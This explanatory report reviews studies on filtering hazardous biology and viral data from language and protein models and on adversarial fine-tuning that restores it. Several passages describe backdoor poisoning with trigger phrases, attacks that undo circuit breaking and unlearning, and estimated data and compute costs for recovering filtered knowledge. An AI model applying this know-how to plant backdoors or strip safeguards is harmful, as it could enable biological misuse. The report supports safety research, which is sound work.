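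Deleting too much can also make a model worse at neighbouring subjects. In a Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the strict filter removed articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The resulting model predicted text on the last three subjects only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 67% less compute. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the resulting model did as well on those three subjects as an unfiltered model trained with 7% less compute. On general subjects such as history and culture, both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because other articles had replaced the deleted ones.

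### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues compared these filters with a method designed to reduce the effect of missed documents. The method is a form of gradient routing, in which the training algorithm controls which of a model's parameters each piece of text can change, so that the developer can delete the unwanted knowledge afterwards.

In the bilingual experiment, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for Spanish, along with 64 of the 2,048 units in the layer's other main component. When the model trains on a story labelled as Spanish, it uses all its parameters to make predictions, but the algorithm updates only the reserved ones. On some of the English stories, the algorithm sets the reserved parameters to zero, which teaches the model to work without them. The remaining stories, including the hidden Spanish ones, have no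 label, and the algorithm can update every parameter when the model trains on them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

Most of what the model learns from the hidden Spanish stories seems to end up in the reserved parameters, though the stories could in principle teach Spanish to the whole model. This effect is known as absorption. Once the labelled stories have made the reserved parameters good at Spanish, the model relies on them whenever it reads Spanish, so further training on Spanish mostly adjusts those parameters.

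To quantify how much knowledge still ends up elsewhere, Shilov and colleagues define a leakage rate. They train ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, which gives a curve linking the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. For a model trained with their method, they look up how many tokens would give an ordinary model the same loss:

leakage rate = Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss / Spanish tokens hidden from the labelling

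In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. The resulting model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage rate of 0.0067. A filter would have to remove about 99.87% of the Spanish text to limit the model's Spanish to the same level.

The leakage rate of a filtered model is always 1, because whatever the filter misses has its full effect. If a filter misses 144 million Spanish tokens, the result is an ordinary model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens, so the two numbers in the fraction are the same. The filter is still useful, since it removed the other 80% of the Spanish tokens.

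In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, the leakage rate stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The rate was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this trend as a sign that the method will work better in larger models, but that is a long extrapolation from models this small.

The researchers also looked for absorption directly, by measuring how strongly each kind of text changes each group of parameters. As expected, unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved parameters much more than English did. But both languages changed the rest of the model by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with such a low leakage rate. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

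The method slows training. With 1% of the Spanish text hidden, the final model was about as good at English as a model with an ordinary filter was after 80% of its training. In the Wikipedia experiment, the slowdown was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of training compute for general knowledge and 38% for medicine, chemistry and the environment. These losses were between those of the weak and strict filters. If the labels catch all of the unwanted text, the method slows training without removing any more than a filter would.

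Roland and colleagues apply the same idea to larger models, adding a small module for each sensitive subject. Text labelled as virology always updates the virology module but updates the main network only half of the time, and unlabelled text updates everything. Deleting the module then removes much of the model's knowledge of the subject. With half of the data unlabelled, the resulting model was as good at the removed subjects as the unfiltered model had been 60% of the way through training. This was better than filtering, which left a model equivalent to the unfiltered one at 85%, but a model at 60% has still learned a lot.

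Their method also saves training compute, regardless of errors. One run yields versions of the model with and without each subject, whereas filtering needs a separate run for every version. In their experiment with five versions, this cut the compute to a fifth. They believe absorption explains the result with missing labels, but have not tested this directly. They also don't know how post-training would affect the separation between modules.

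Both groups chose at random which documents to leave unlabelled, so these resembled the labelled ones, which is probably the easiest case for absorption. A real filter tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in another language or with unusual vocabulary, and these may not activate the reserved parameters strongly enough for absorption. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also distinguishes the random errors in earlier work from the systematic blind spots of the automatic monitors in its own experiments. It applies gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, up from a previous maximum of 5 billion. However, it trains small additions to a finished model whose other parameters stay fixed, so its results don't show how well the approach would work in pretraining.

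### Do larger models need more accurate filters?

Shilov and colleagues argue that they do, based on research into data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

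The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the backdoor's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

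If hazardous knowledge worked like this, filters would face an impossible standard. Suppose that k missed documents are enough to teach it. In a corpus of N documents with prevalence p, the filter must then satisfy:

recall > 1 − k / (pN)

In the worked example, with 2 million hazardous documents and k = 250, recall would have to be about 99.99%. For a corpus 20 times as large, it would have to be above 99.999%.

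The filtering experiments seem to show the opposite. Rathi and Radford found that the same filter set larger models back further, and Roland and colleagues found this too in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because a small model improves at virology mostly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology itself, which a filtered model can't learn from other text.

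These findings are compatible with those on backdoors, partly because Souly and colleagues measured whether a behaviour appeared at all, while the filtering studies measured the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model. That gap can widen even as both models improve.

A model may also learn backdoors and broad knowledge differently. A backdoor is a single rule that all 250 documents demonstrate, and its trigger is so rare that nothing in the clean text contradicts it. Expertise in virology consists of thousands of facts, and 250 papers that a filter missed might mention most of them once or not at all. Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

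*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that facts can be too diluted in training text for a model to learn. The researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how well models recalled them. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none when the biographies made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training didn't help when the share was below the threshold for recall. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

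Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever lowers the overall loss most. In simplified form, let M be the model's capacity and s the share of biographies, and suppose that loss on web text falls as M^(−a). One more unit of capacity devoted to web text then lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to (1 − s) × M^(−a − 1), and one devoted to biographies lowers it by an amount proportional to s. The biographies become worth storing above a critical share s*, given by:

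s* / (1 − s*) ∝ M^(−(a + 1))

The critical share falls as models grow, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and has capacity to spare. If a were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity could learn facts at about a twentieth of the share, provided that the share is small. Developers usually train a model that size on about ten times as much text, so on this simplified account each fact would need to appear only half as many times in the corpus. Dilution would therefore protect large models less than small ones from the documents a filter misses.

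That brings broad knowledge closer to the backdoor result than it first appears. But invented biographies are an extreme case, since no fact in them helps a model predict any other. Facts in virology are connected to each other and to ordinary biology, so a model may need fewer examples to learn them. The critical shares in these experiments were also far larger than any realistic share of hazardous text, partly because small models had to learn hundreds of thousands of biographies at once.

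Two other studies fixed the share of planted text rather than the amount. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a given share, the planted text shifted the preferences of pretrained models about equally from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest models had seen about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest, so they should have shifted further if only the number of tokens mattered. However, the pattern was clearest at the higher shares, where the effect may have been close to its maximum.

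*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much a model's predictions on clean text worsen when some of its training text is corrupted. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share. This result concerns the loss of a general ability, not the gain of a forbidden one, but it is further evidence that broad properties of a model don't follow the fixed-number rule for backdoors.

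Hazardous knowledge could behave in either way, depending on what it consists of. A short set of instructions copied across many web pages resembles a backdoor, because the same few facts appear repeatedly in the training data. The practical knowledge needed to grow and modify a virus is more like the biographies, though with more connections between the facts. To find out which comparison is better, researchers would have to keep the number of missed hazardous documents fixed while increasing the size of the model and the rest of its corpus. In the filtering experiments to date, the amount of missed text grew along with the model and the corpus.

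## Fine-tuning attacks on filtered language models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further to try to restore knowledge that the developer removed. This is called adversarial fine-tuning, and it is the most direct test of whether filtering lasts. Filtered models have generally resisted it better than models whose developers suppressed a subject after pretraining, but it is less clear how much protection filtering gives. In one study, about 100,000 tokens of text were enough to undo a filter, while in another, more than 300 million tokens were not enough.

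### Measuring recovery

Researchers fine-tune the filtered model on the missing subject and test it at intervals against the unfiltered model, which gets no extra training. The recovery cost is the amount of training at which the two draw level:

recovery cost = smallest number of fine-tuning tokens after which the filtered model matches the unfiltered one on the forget domain

The amount of text needed to recover filtered knowledge depends on the attack as well as the model. Rathi and Radford, for example, tried several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) on every model and kept the one that recovered fastest. A better attack might need less text, so the measured amount is only an upper limit on what the best attack would need. If the model has not recovered when the researchers stop training, they learn only that this attack needs more text than they gave it.

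### A long attack on the biology models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 papers on risky biology from which they had drawn their blocklist. The attack made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and 10,000 training steps. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all of a model's parameters and twice training only a small set of added ones, and averaged the results.

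This attack was long by the standards of the field. Post-training safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. In ten earlier papers that tried to extract this kind of biology knowledge from language models with at least a billion parameters, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps. OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, extensively but did not publish the number of steps. The attack text also favoured the attacker because it included sources of the WMDP-Bio questions.

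Published accounts disagree about whether the attack succeeded. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short posts, O'Brien writes that the fine-tuned models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' definition, under which a filter is tamper-resistant only if the filtered model's WMDP-Bio score is still below the unfiltered model's after the attack. However, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes 305 million tokens. They appear to have mistaken the length of the attack for the number of tokens needed for recovery. The filtered models had not recovered when the attack ended, so recovery through this attack would take more than 305 million tokens, and nobody knows how many more.

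O'Brien and colleagues claim resistance rather than robustness. They do not expect a filtered model to withstand training on an unlimited amount of good text, and the attack still raised the scores.

Repeating the attack with harmless text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers did not change the filtered models' scores on risky biology. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could undo circuit breaking without meaning to. General encyclopedia articles are unlikely to have taught the model specialised virology, so the circuit-broken model must still have had most of that knowledge in its weights.

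In O'Brien and colleagues' tampering tests, filtering did worse than circuit breaking only against an attack that altered the model's internal activations without retraining it. This attack raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio but not on the cloze version, so the researchers suspect that it led the models to use tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against this attack, and may have helped slightly against fine-tuning. Mixing false biology into the training data also seemed to slow the recovery of filtered knowledge a little, but only on multiple-choice questions. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt.

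*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse in a 293-step attack on the same models. This is a reason not to treat how quickly a model recovers filtered knowledge as a direct measure of how much information the filter kept out, though it does not show that the 10,000-step attack could have succeeded.

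### Filtering compared with unlearning

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking. Two other studies compared it with the unlearning method RMU.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on a mixture of half biology and half other articles. The model treated with RMU matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology after 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps and 85 million tokens. The strictly filtered model, whose training data also lacked three neighbouring subjects, took 350 steps and 92 million tokens. Removing those subjects therefore increased the training needed for recovery by only about 8%, a small gain compared with the damage to the model's knowledge of them.

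Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia corpus, or about 137 million tokens. To catch up, the filtered models needed 60% to 70% as much biology text as the corpus had contained. They were learning the subject almost from scratch, as expected if the filter had kept it out. The RMU model needed only about a tenth as much, which suggests that it was mostly regaining access to knowledge it still contained.

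The model trained with gradient routing, which confines biology to a removable set of parameters, also took 92 million tokens to recover. But it had somewhat weaker general knowledge than the filtered models, which might have made it slower to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the gradient-routing model's. In the later stages of the attack, the gradient-routing model recovered at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model matched in this way.

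Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering. They fine-tuned their models on medical articles until the loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, compared with 3 times for loss masking, which leaves medical words visible, and 13 times for token removal, which blanks them out. The filters that had removed more medical knowledge took more tokens to undo. A document filter leaves medical passages scattered through the rest of the corpus, so the attacker has less to restore.

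Before the attack, the RMU models appeared to have by far the least medical knowledge. One started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. That loss is equivalent to picking the next token at random from about 46,000 equally likely options. A couple of fine-tuning steps reversed most of RMU's effect, while the filtered models improved gradually. A developer who tested the models only before fine-tuning would therefore have chosen RMU, even though it was easier to undo.

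The results on scale are less encouraging than those for filtering without an attack. As models grew, the attacker needed a smaller share of the original training compute to undo every safeguard. The share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage widened, but filtering also became cheaper to undo relative to the cost of the model. A larger model loses more from filtering, but it also learns faster from whatever text the attacker supplies. (In protein models the share grew with size instead.)

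### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filtered model lacks knowledge of a subject only because its training data omitted it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could also train the model to perform badly on that subject while it is still learning everything else.

They used medicine as the proxy domain and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones until they had taken out 20% of the corpus's tokens. They then used the most medical of these documents, equal to 5% of the corpus, as negative examples. The model trained normally on the remaining text, but after every 50 steps it took one step on the negative examples in the opposite direction. In simplified form, with w for the weights and η for the learning rate:

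ordinary step: w ← w − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

suppression step: w ← w + cη × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Subtracting it makes the text easier to predict, and adding it makes the text harder to predict. The constant c sets the strength of suppression and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. A suppression step may damage knowledge that medicine shares with other subjects, but the next 50 ordinary steps can repair some of that damage. With one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, the method adds roughly 2% to the number of training steps.

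The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on other medical articles. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Token filter | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
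| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining increased the difficulty by only about half. The RMU figure is not comparable with those of the other studies, which applied RMU to models that had fully learned the subject.

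The side effects were modest. In the largest model, loss on ordinary web text hardly changed, but loss on the correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than in the unfiltered model. The increase was 0.44 with document filtering alone and 1.01 with token filtering. Some damage was probably unavoidable because biology is so close to medicine.

Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients to smooth out each step. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps, and this choice mattered a good deal. When the two kinds of step shared averages, the models looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of the attack. Sharing averages also did enormous damage to the models' ability in biology. As with RMU, a large loss of ability before an attack was a poor predictor of how the model would respond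 to it.

Starting suppression after 60% of pretraining gave somewhat more resistance than starting at the beginning, but usually harmed biology more. In the 521-million-parameter model, the early start kept about 85% of that resistance and did noticeably less harm. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model has to develop separate representations of medicine and other subjects before training can damage one without the other, and that larger models reach this point sooner. They did not test this explanation directly.

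The factor of 20 also depends on how the researchers measured recovery. They continued the attack on the two largest models until it had used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining, and tested the models on medical questions as well as articles. By then, the suppressed models were still worse at the questions than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. Suppression may therefore slow the start of recovery more than it limits what an attacker eventually gets. The researchers did only one pretraining run per setting and have not yet combined suppression with token filtering.

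### Why the token counts differ so widely

The table below compares the four studies. The figures for Shilov and colleagues include only the biology half of the fine-tuning text.

| Study | Model size | Forget domain | Measure of recovery | Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Risky biology | WMDP-Bio score | Document filters | More than 305 million | More than 0.055% |
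| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology articles | RMU | 13 million | 0.35% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology articles | Weak document filter | 85 million | 2.3% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology articles | Strict document filter | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical articles | Document filter | 1.5 times as many as RMU | – |
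| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical articles | Loss masking | 3 times as many as RMU | – |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical articles | Token removal | 13 times as many as RMU | – |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical articles | Document filter | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical articles | Token filter | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
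| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical articles | Document filter with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

Undoing a document filter took 85 million tokens in one study and 0.10 million in another, but this does not mean that one filter was 850 times better.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the loss measures. In *DETER*, the document filter removed about 4 billion tokens from the largest model's corpus, and the attacker closed the resulting gap in loss with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel. That is enough text for a model to learn the abbreviations, headings and way of reporting results used in medical articles, which lowers the loss, but not enough to learn much medicine. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine mainly from educational web pages and had not been trained on this style, so the filtered model could match its loss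 while still knowing less. Shilov and colleagues pretrained, attacked and tested their models on Wikipedia. Their unfiltered model already knew how Wikipedia articles read, so the attacker had to supply actual biology.

This explanation is an inference, because neither study separated style from knowledge. Researchers could separate them by fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same articles and checking when, if ever, the filtered model catches up with this fine-tuned version. If the explanation is right, the very low figures for medicine understate how long the missing knowledge takes to return.

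An exam score is much less sensitive to style. It also rises slowly, because each question depends on a particular fact that the attacker's text may mention only once. This may partly explain why 305 million tokens were not enough for the biology models to match their unfiltered counterpart, even though its score was low.

Token counts also depend on how much text the model reads in each training step. Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 biology tokens per step, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,000. The attack on the biology models therefore took about thirty times as many steps as the attack on the Wikipedia models, but less than four times as many tokens. With fewer tokens per step, the attack on the Wikipedia models might have undone the filtering with less text.

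Expressing the amount of fine-tuning as a share of pretraining does not make attacks comparable across studies, because the same attack is a smaller share of a longer pretraining run and the studies' runs differed greatly in length. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 tokens per parameter, Glarou and Jaggi about 20, and Shilov and colleagues about 15.

Comparisons within a study are safer, because the attacker, the text and the measure stay the same. Within studies, document filtering took between 1.5 and 7 times as much text to undo as RMU, and token removal took 13 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues report an advantage of more than ten times over post-training safeguards, but only for their own subject and test. These ratios also vary between studies. Token filtering took about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering in *DETER* and almost nine times as much in the experiments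 by Rathi and Radford, although both used the same proxy domain and kind of attack. The studies used different filtering rates and training algorithms, either of which could explain the gap.

### What resistance is worth

Maiwald and colleagues argue that these token counts would be little obstacle to a real attacker, which matters to developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights. They estimate that one run of the attack on the biology models took about 10 hours on a single GPU, or $50 at $5 an hour, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

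The $50 estimate of the computing cost is sound. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 GPU-hours to pretrain one model on 550 billion tokens, so 305 million tokens would take about nine GPU-hours at the same speed. But the conclusion does not quite follow, because the 305-million-token run recovered only part of the filtered knowledge, and the cost of recovering all of it is unknown. Still, if full recovery took twenty times as much training, it would cost only about $1,000, which would hardly stop a serious attacker.

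O'Brien and colleagues don't dispute this. They write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect data to be the obstacle. According to Li and colleagues, building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree. Their estimate assumes that suitable data is readily available, but they say this may not always be true and that some attackers may not be able to fine-tune a language model at all. They left the cost of data out of their own protein experiments because most protein sequences are public.

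The $200,000 figure overestimates an attacker's costs. It covers more subjects than biology, and it includes exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The training text consists of existing papers, so much of the expense was paying experts to choose and label them carefully enough for research. An attacker could use a less carefully chosen collection, although nobody has measured how much less effective the attack would be.

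The figure is too low in other respects. The WMDP papers are a fairly harmless proxy that could be shared with other researchers. Genuinely dangerous material is scarcer, and choosing it well takes knowledge that the attacker is presumably trying to get from the model. Compute is cheap, but an attacker can't easily make up for a small collection by training on it for longer. The biology models had already been trained on every paper twice without catching up, and each further pass is likely to teach them less because the text contains no new facts.

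The strength of the data argument depends mainly on how much text an attack needs. The papers in the biology attack averaged about 6,200 tokens. If weapons knowledge returned as quickly as loss on medical articles recovered in *DETER*, an attacker would need only 16 such papers to undo a document filter, or about 340 if the developer had added suppression. A small team could collect those without much money. If the knowledge returned as slowly as exam scores did, an attacker would need more than 24,000, and having experts select them would be a serious obstacle. The exam result is probably the better guide because it concerns facts about a subject close to the dangerous one, but it comes from a single study of one model size.

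The data argument has a weakness even if the data is expensive, because only one person has to pay for it. Someone who collects the text and uses it to restore a model's filtered knowledge can publish the new weights for everyone else to download for free. The cost of data would deter an isolated attacker much more than it would deter a well-funded group or a hobbyist community that enjoys removing safeguards.

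O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the success of the attack. Researchers could measure this by having teams with different budgets and levels of expertise collect text on a filtered subject that serves as a harmless proxy, then fine-tuning the same model on each collection. All four studies here gave the attacker a good supply of relevant text, so they measured only the effort of fine-tuning, which both sides agree is small.

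An attacker may also have no reason to restore the filtered model. The unfiltered biology model scored only 43% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it on much less text than commercial developers use. Two open-weight models of similar size, Olmo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 58% and 65% without any attack. An attacker would do better to download one of those than to fine-tune a filtered model back to 43%. The difficulty of recovering filtered knowledge therefore matters most when the filtered model is much more capable than any unfiltered model the attacker could download.

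## Protein and genome models filtered by virus type

Filters for language models rely on classifiers because web pages aren't labeled for hazardous biology, and the classifiers' mistakes affect every result. Models trained on proteins or DNA largely avoid this problem because public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so developers can identify viruses and exclude them. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, filtering weakened the models on viral proteins and little else, but less than $80 of computing restored the lost ability.

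### What the models learn from sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns by filling in letters that the training algorithm has hidden. Genome models learn in a similar way from the four letters of DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that one of them, Evo 2, learns to predict the next letter just as a language model predicts the next word.

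Protein and genome models can learn about a sequence's function without a description of it, because evolution affects which sequences appear in the data. Organisms with a damaging mutation tend to leave fewer descendants, so such mutations are rare in the databases, and a trained model gives them a low probability. Researchers can therefore use the model to predict which changes a protein would tolerate.

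The same ability might help someone design a more dangerous virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that developers can't train these models to refuse such work, because the models can't detect a user's intent. Filtering therefore matters more for these models than for chatbots, which have other safeguards.

### Four filters and three tests

For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained 23 models from scratch. They used the architecture of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They took their data from UniRef50, a database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group. They built four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones do.

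| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, so tier 2 leaves out viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers also defined two narrower groups for testing, influenza A and a set of human pathogens on government control lists.

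The labels needed only a few corrections by hand, but the boundary between viral and non-viral proteins is still unclear. Genes pass between viruses and their hosts, so some proteins labelled as non-viral closely resemble viral ones. Tier 0 also removes these similar proteins, which outnumber the viral ones by more than four to one.

Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, each a single amino acid. The researchers first tested ordinary prediction by hiding one amino acid at a time in proteins kept out of training and measuring each model's loss on the correct one.

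The second test used laboratory experiments in which biologists had made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. For a mutation that replaces amino acid *a* with *b*, the model's score is:

score = log(probability of *b*) − log(probability of *a*)

with the original amino acid hidden. The researchers compared the model's ranking of the mutations with the laboratory's, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for 31 viral and 186 non-viral experiments.

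The third test used a simple probe, trained on 20 non-viral proteins, to predict a protein's contacts from the model's internal activity. Contacts are pairs of amino acids that touch when the protein folds, even though they may be far apart in the chain.

### The effect grows with model size

The table shows how much worse filtering made the models on viral proteins.

| Model size | Increase in loss, tier 1 | Further increase with tier 0 | Change in mutation correlation, tier 1 |
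|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 in loss means the filtered model is as uncertain as if it had 19% more equally likely amino acids to choose from. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. In the largest model, contact prediction accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose slightly on non-viral proteins.

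The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster with size, as in Rathi and Radford's language models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the tier-1 model's by 0.071. The tier-1 model thus got about 36% of the unfiltered model's improvement on viral proteins (uncertainty range 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on non-viral proteins. Filtering made almost no difference to the smallest models, probably because they learned so little about viruses even with the viral data.

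The third column shows that, in the largest model, also removing the non-viral relatives increased the damage by half. Larger models seem to be better at learning about viral proteins from similar non-viral ones, so a filter that removes only proteins labeled as viral may become less effective as models grow.

Filtering also hurt predictions of viral fitness, such as how well a virus grows, more than predictions of protein stability. This makes sense if stability depends on physical rules that hold for all proteins, which a model can learn from non-viral proteins.

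Maiwald and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model. Their significance tests show that a difference would probably hold for other proteins, but not that it would reappear if they retrained the models. The effect of filtering grew steadily across five model sizes, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. They also tested only one architecture and stopped training at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The effect was still growing at that point, so they may have underestimated it.

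### Most of the damage is in one family

The averages don't show the large differences between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model with the tier-1 filter, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among the families with enough test proteins. The next-largest contributor accounted for less than 7%.

The mutation test gave similar results. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 across six retrovirus experiments, which account for more than half of the total drop across all 31 experiments. The researchers could not be confident of a loss in any other family. In the nine experiments on the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by an average of only 0.018.

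Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, and across families, filtering tended to do the most damage where the unfiltered model was strongest. Filtering may therefore have had little effect on influenza because ESM-2, which is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, had little ability there to lose. The researchers had also removed close relatives of 917 influenza proteins from every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to keep their tests fair. This may have left the unfiltered model with less influenza data to learn from.

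For safety, a developer cares most about the dangerous viruses, but the tier-1 filter had less effect on these than on other human viruses. In the 650-million-parameter model, it raised the loss by 0.361 on human viruses outside the control lists, but by only 0.070 on the listed pathogens and 0.008 on influenza A. A protein model that was better at these dangerous viruses would have more capability for a filter to remove, but nobody has yet measured how much a filter would remove.

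### Restoring the lost ability

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Recovering ordinary prediction in the largest model took the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). They put the cost at $47 to $79 of GPU time. Pretraining that model would cost about $19,000 at the same prices, so an attacker would pay less than 0.5% of the pretraining cost.

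Fine-tuning did not recover all of the lost performance. By the end, the models' correlation was more than 0.05 below the unfiltered model's on at most two of 45 viral mutation experiments, and the largest gap was 0.136. The models also got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

The evidence that the ability itself came back is better here than in the language-model experiments, where fine-tuning may have taught only the style of medical articles rather than restoring knowledge. The researchers gave the recovered and unfiltered models the same further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, and the two models' correlations on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other. If the recovery had been superficial, the recovered model would probably have fallen behind.

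They also gave the largest tier-0 model this further training without first restoring the viral proteins, using only measurements from non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model scored about 0.257 before this training, so training on permitted data closed 63% of the gap.

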